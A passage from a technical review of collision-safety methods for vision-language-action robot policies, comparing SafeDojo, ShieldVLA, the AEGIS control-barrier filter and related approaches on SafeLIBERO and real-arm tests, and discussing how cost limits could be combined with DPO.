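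It is unclear how such weak labels led to such large gains. When Tayal and Nambi replaced them with a plain collision signal, the average cost on the TurtleBot fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but safe success also fell, from 54 to 31 per cent. On the fetching task, safe success rose from 49 to 60 per cent, but the cost also rose, from 5.5 to 7.1.

If the critic wrongly classifies a state as safe, the policy trains there on reward with no safety penalty, and if it wrongly classifies a state as dangerous, the policy stops learning the task there. The critic can learn the boundary between safe and dangerous states only from states the robot has visited, so learning it is difficult when accidents are rare. For these reasons, Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical and do not offer a guarantee.

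Their policy was also more robust than SafeVLA's to changes in colour and lighting. They suggest that the critic becomes more conservative in unfamiliar scenes and so steers the robot towards recovery earlier. But they also say that the robot runs without the critic after training, so this can't explain the result.

### Practising inside a video model

SafeVLA and ShieldVLA learn from collisions during practice, which are acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the practice into a learned video world model, as WMPO does, and adds a small network called the safety head. The safety head estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step of a proposed chunk of eight actions, given the current scene.

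The policy, a version of OpenVLA that outputs action tokens, trains with GRPO on groups of 16 imagined runs. It scores the reward and the cost separately within each group and then combines them with the multiplier:

$$\hat A_i=\hat A_i^{\,r}-\lambda\,\hat A_i^{\,c}.$$

The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision raises the cost even when the run is long. The limit on this cost is 0.2.

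The method still needs examples of collisions. For each group of four tasks, its world model and safety head were trained on 1,500 recorded simulation runs, half of them with collisions. By comparison, SafeVLA's method produced 4,282 unsafe runs while training on one such group.

The tests use SafeLIBERO, a benchmark from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Its first level places an obstacle near the target object, and its second places one in the robot's path. All the policies below started from the same SFT model, which was trained on collision-free demonstrations. WMPO has no safety cost. The collision-free rates are averages of the paper's results for individual tasks.

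| SafeLIBERO level I, per cent | Task success | Collision-free runs | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1 | 63.9 | 39.0 |
| WMPO | 60.6 | 64.4 | 44.9 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 72.8 | 53.3 |

SafeDojo beat SafeVLA in safe success by 8.3 points, which is more than three standard errors. Most of that lead comes from completing more tasks, because the two methods avoided collisions about equally often. SafeDojo also trained a separate policy for each task, which may have helped. On the second level, which neither method had trained on, SafeDojo's safe success was 49.6 per cent and SafeVLA's was 49.5 per cent.

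The results differ more on a real Franka arm. The developers put a box in the robot's path and ran ten trials of each of five tasks. SafeDojo completed 35 of the 50 trials without touching the box, compared with 18 for SafeVLA and 5 for the SFT policy. WoVR, which also uses a world model but has no safety cost, completed 33 trials but hit the box in 22 of them. SafeDojo's training used no unsafe runs on the real robot.

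Letting the multiplier $\lambda$ adjust during training made little difference in SafeDojo's ablation. On one simulated task, safe success was 48 per cent when $\lambda$ started at 0.3 and could adjust, and 46 per cent when it stayed fixed. The starting value mattered much more, with safe success of 38 per cent at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, which gives $\lambda$ little time to move away from a poor starting value. SafeDojo therefore required choosing a penalty weight by experiment, which Lagrangian training is meant to avoid.

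The limit also applies to predicted collisions, not real ones. At the end of training, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, yet the tuned policies still collided in 27 per cent of level I runs. These figures measure different things, but they show that meeting the limit in imagined scenes does not determine the collision rate in practice. The safety head was fairly accurate on imagined scenes, ranking a step with contact above one without contact 91 to 97 per cent of the time, but its labels record only whether contact occurred, not how hard it was. The video model's errors can also accumulate over a long task, and the policy then trains in scenes that no longer resemble the real one.

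### Correcting actions at run time

AEGIS, a system by Hu and colleagues, leaves the policy's weights unchanged and corrects its actions just before the robot executes them. It first uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to get in the way. An object detector and depth cameras then locate that object, and the software encloses it in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another.

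Let $h$ be the distance between the two ellipsoids and $\dot h$ its rate of change. If the policy proposes an action $u_{\text{VLA}}$, the robot instead executes the solution of

$$\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-10\,h.$$

This is the smallest change to the action that satisfies a limit on how fast the gap may close. At a distance of 10 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 1 cm, the limit is 10 cm/s, and at zero the gripper may not move closer. Actions that already meet this condition pass through unchanged. Control engineers call $h$ a control barrier function. The calculation takes about 0.4 ms per step.

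With π0.5 as the policy, the share of collision-free runs on SafeLIBERO rose from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, and from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent with full movement. Task success also rose, from 50.9 to 68.1 per cent without rotation and from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent with full movement. Hu and colleagues explain that collisions often caused failures, for example when the arm knocked an obstacle in front of the target. They also ran the system on a real arm but give no success rates for those runs.

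Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. Collisions still happened in 22 to 31 per cent of runs because these conditions often failed. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object or the detector misplaced it. The software also discards the outermost fifth of the measured points as noise, which can make an obstacle look smaller than it is. The proof covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

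The safety filter's corrections can also cause a form of drift without changing the policy. To avoid an obstacle, the filter may lift the arm to a height that rarely appears in the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues observed that the policy could then behave erratically and fail to return to the task. Unfamiliar states are a problem for all imitation learning, but here the safety system itself puts the robot in them.

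The effect of AEGIS on success depends heavily on the policy. When SafeDojo applied it to its SFT model on level I, collision-free runs rose from 63.9 to 81.5 per cent, but task success fell from 52.1 to 32.4 per cent and safe success from 39.0 to 28.5 per cent. One possible reason is that this model already avoided many obstacles, so the filter had fewer failures to prevent, but its corrections still led the robot into unfamiliar states.

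Protecting more of the robot can worsen the trade-off between safety and task success. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that covers the whole arm. On the SafeLIBERO tasks that vary the object, it raised the share of collision-free runs from 73.5 per cent with AEGIS to 94.2 per cent, but task success fell from 68.2 to 39.0 per cent. On the tasks that vary the layout, collision-free runs rose from 70.5 to 89.8 per cent with almost no loss of task success.

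A gentler option is to correct the action while the policy is still generating it. In a flow-matching policy, later denoising steps can adapt to a correction made at an early step. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 81.6 per cent task success and 82.8 per cent collision-free runs with this approach, compared with 68.1 and 77.9 per cent for AEGIS.

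Run-time correction and constrained training could also work together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy trained with constraints proposes fewer unsafe actions, so a run-time system has less to correct. With fewer corrections, the robot should also enter unfamiliar states less often.

### Combining a cost limit with DPO

None of the four methods, SafeVLA, ShieldVLA, SafeDojo and AEGIS, uses a direct preference loss. AEGIS would be the easiest to combine with one because it needs only the policy's proposed action, so it would work the same way on a policy tuned with DPO.

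A multiplier is harder to add to DPO because updating it requires the current policy's average cost, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. A developer could solve this by training in rounds, as GRAPE does. After each round, the robot would collect new runs, and the developer would measure their average cost, update $\lambda$, and rank the runs by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost to make the next set of pairs.

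Even then, $\lambda$ would have less effect than in reinforcement learning, because DPO uses only the order of the two runs in a pair. In the example with the cup, every $\lambda$ above 0.5 ranks the careful route above the fast one, so raising it from 0.6 to 3 would not change the loss on that pair, however far the policy was above its limit.
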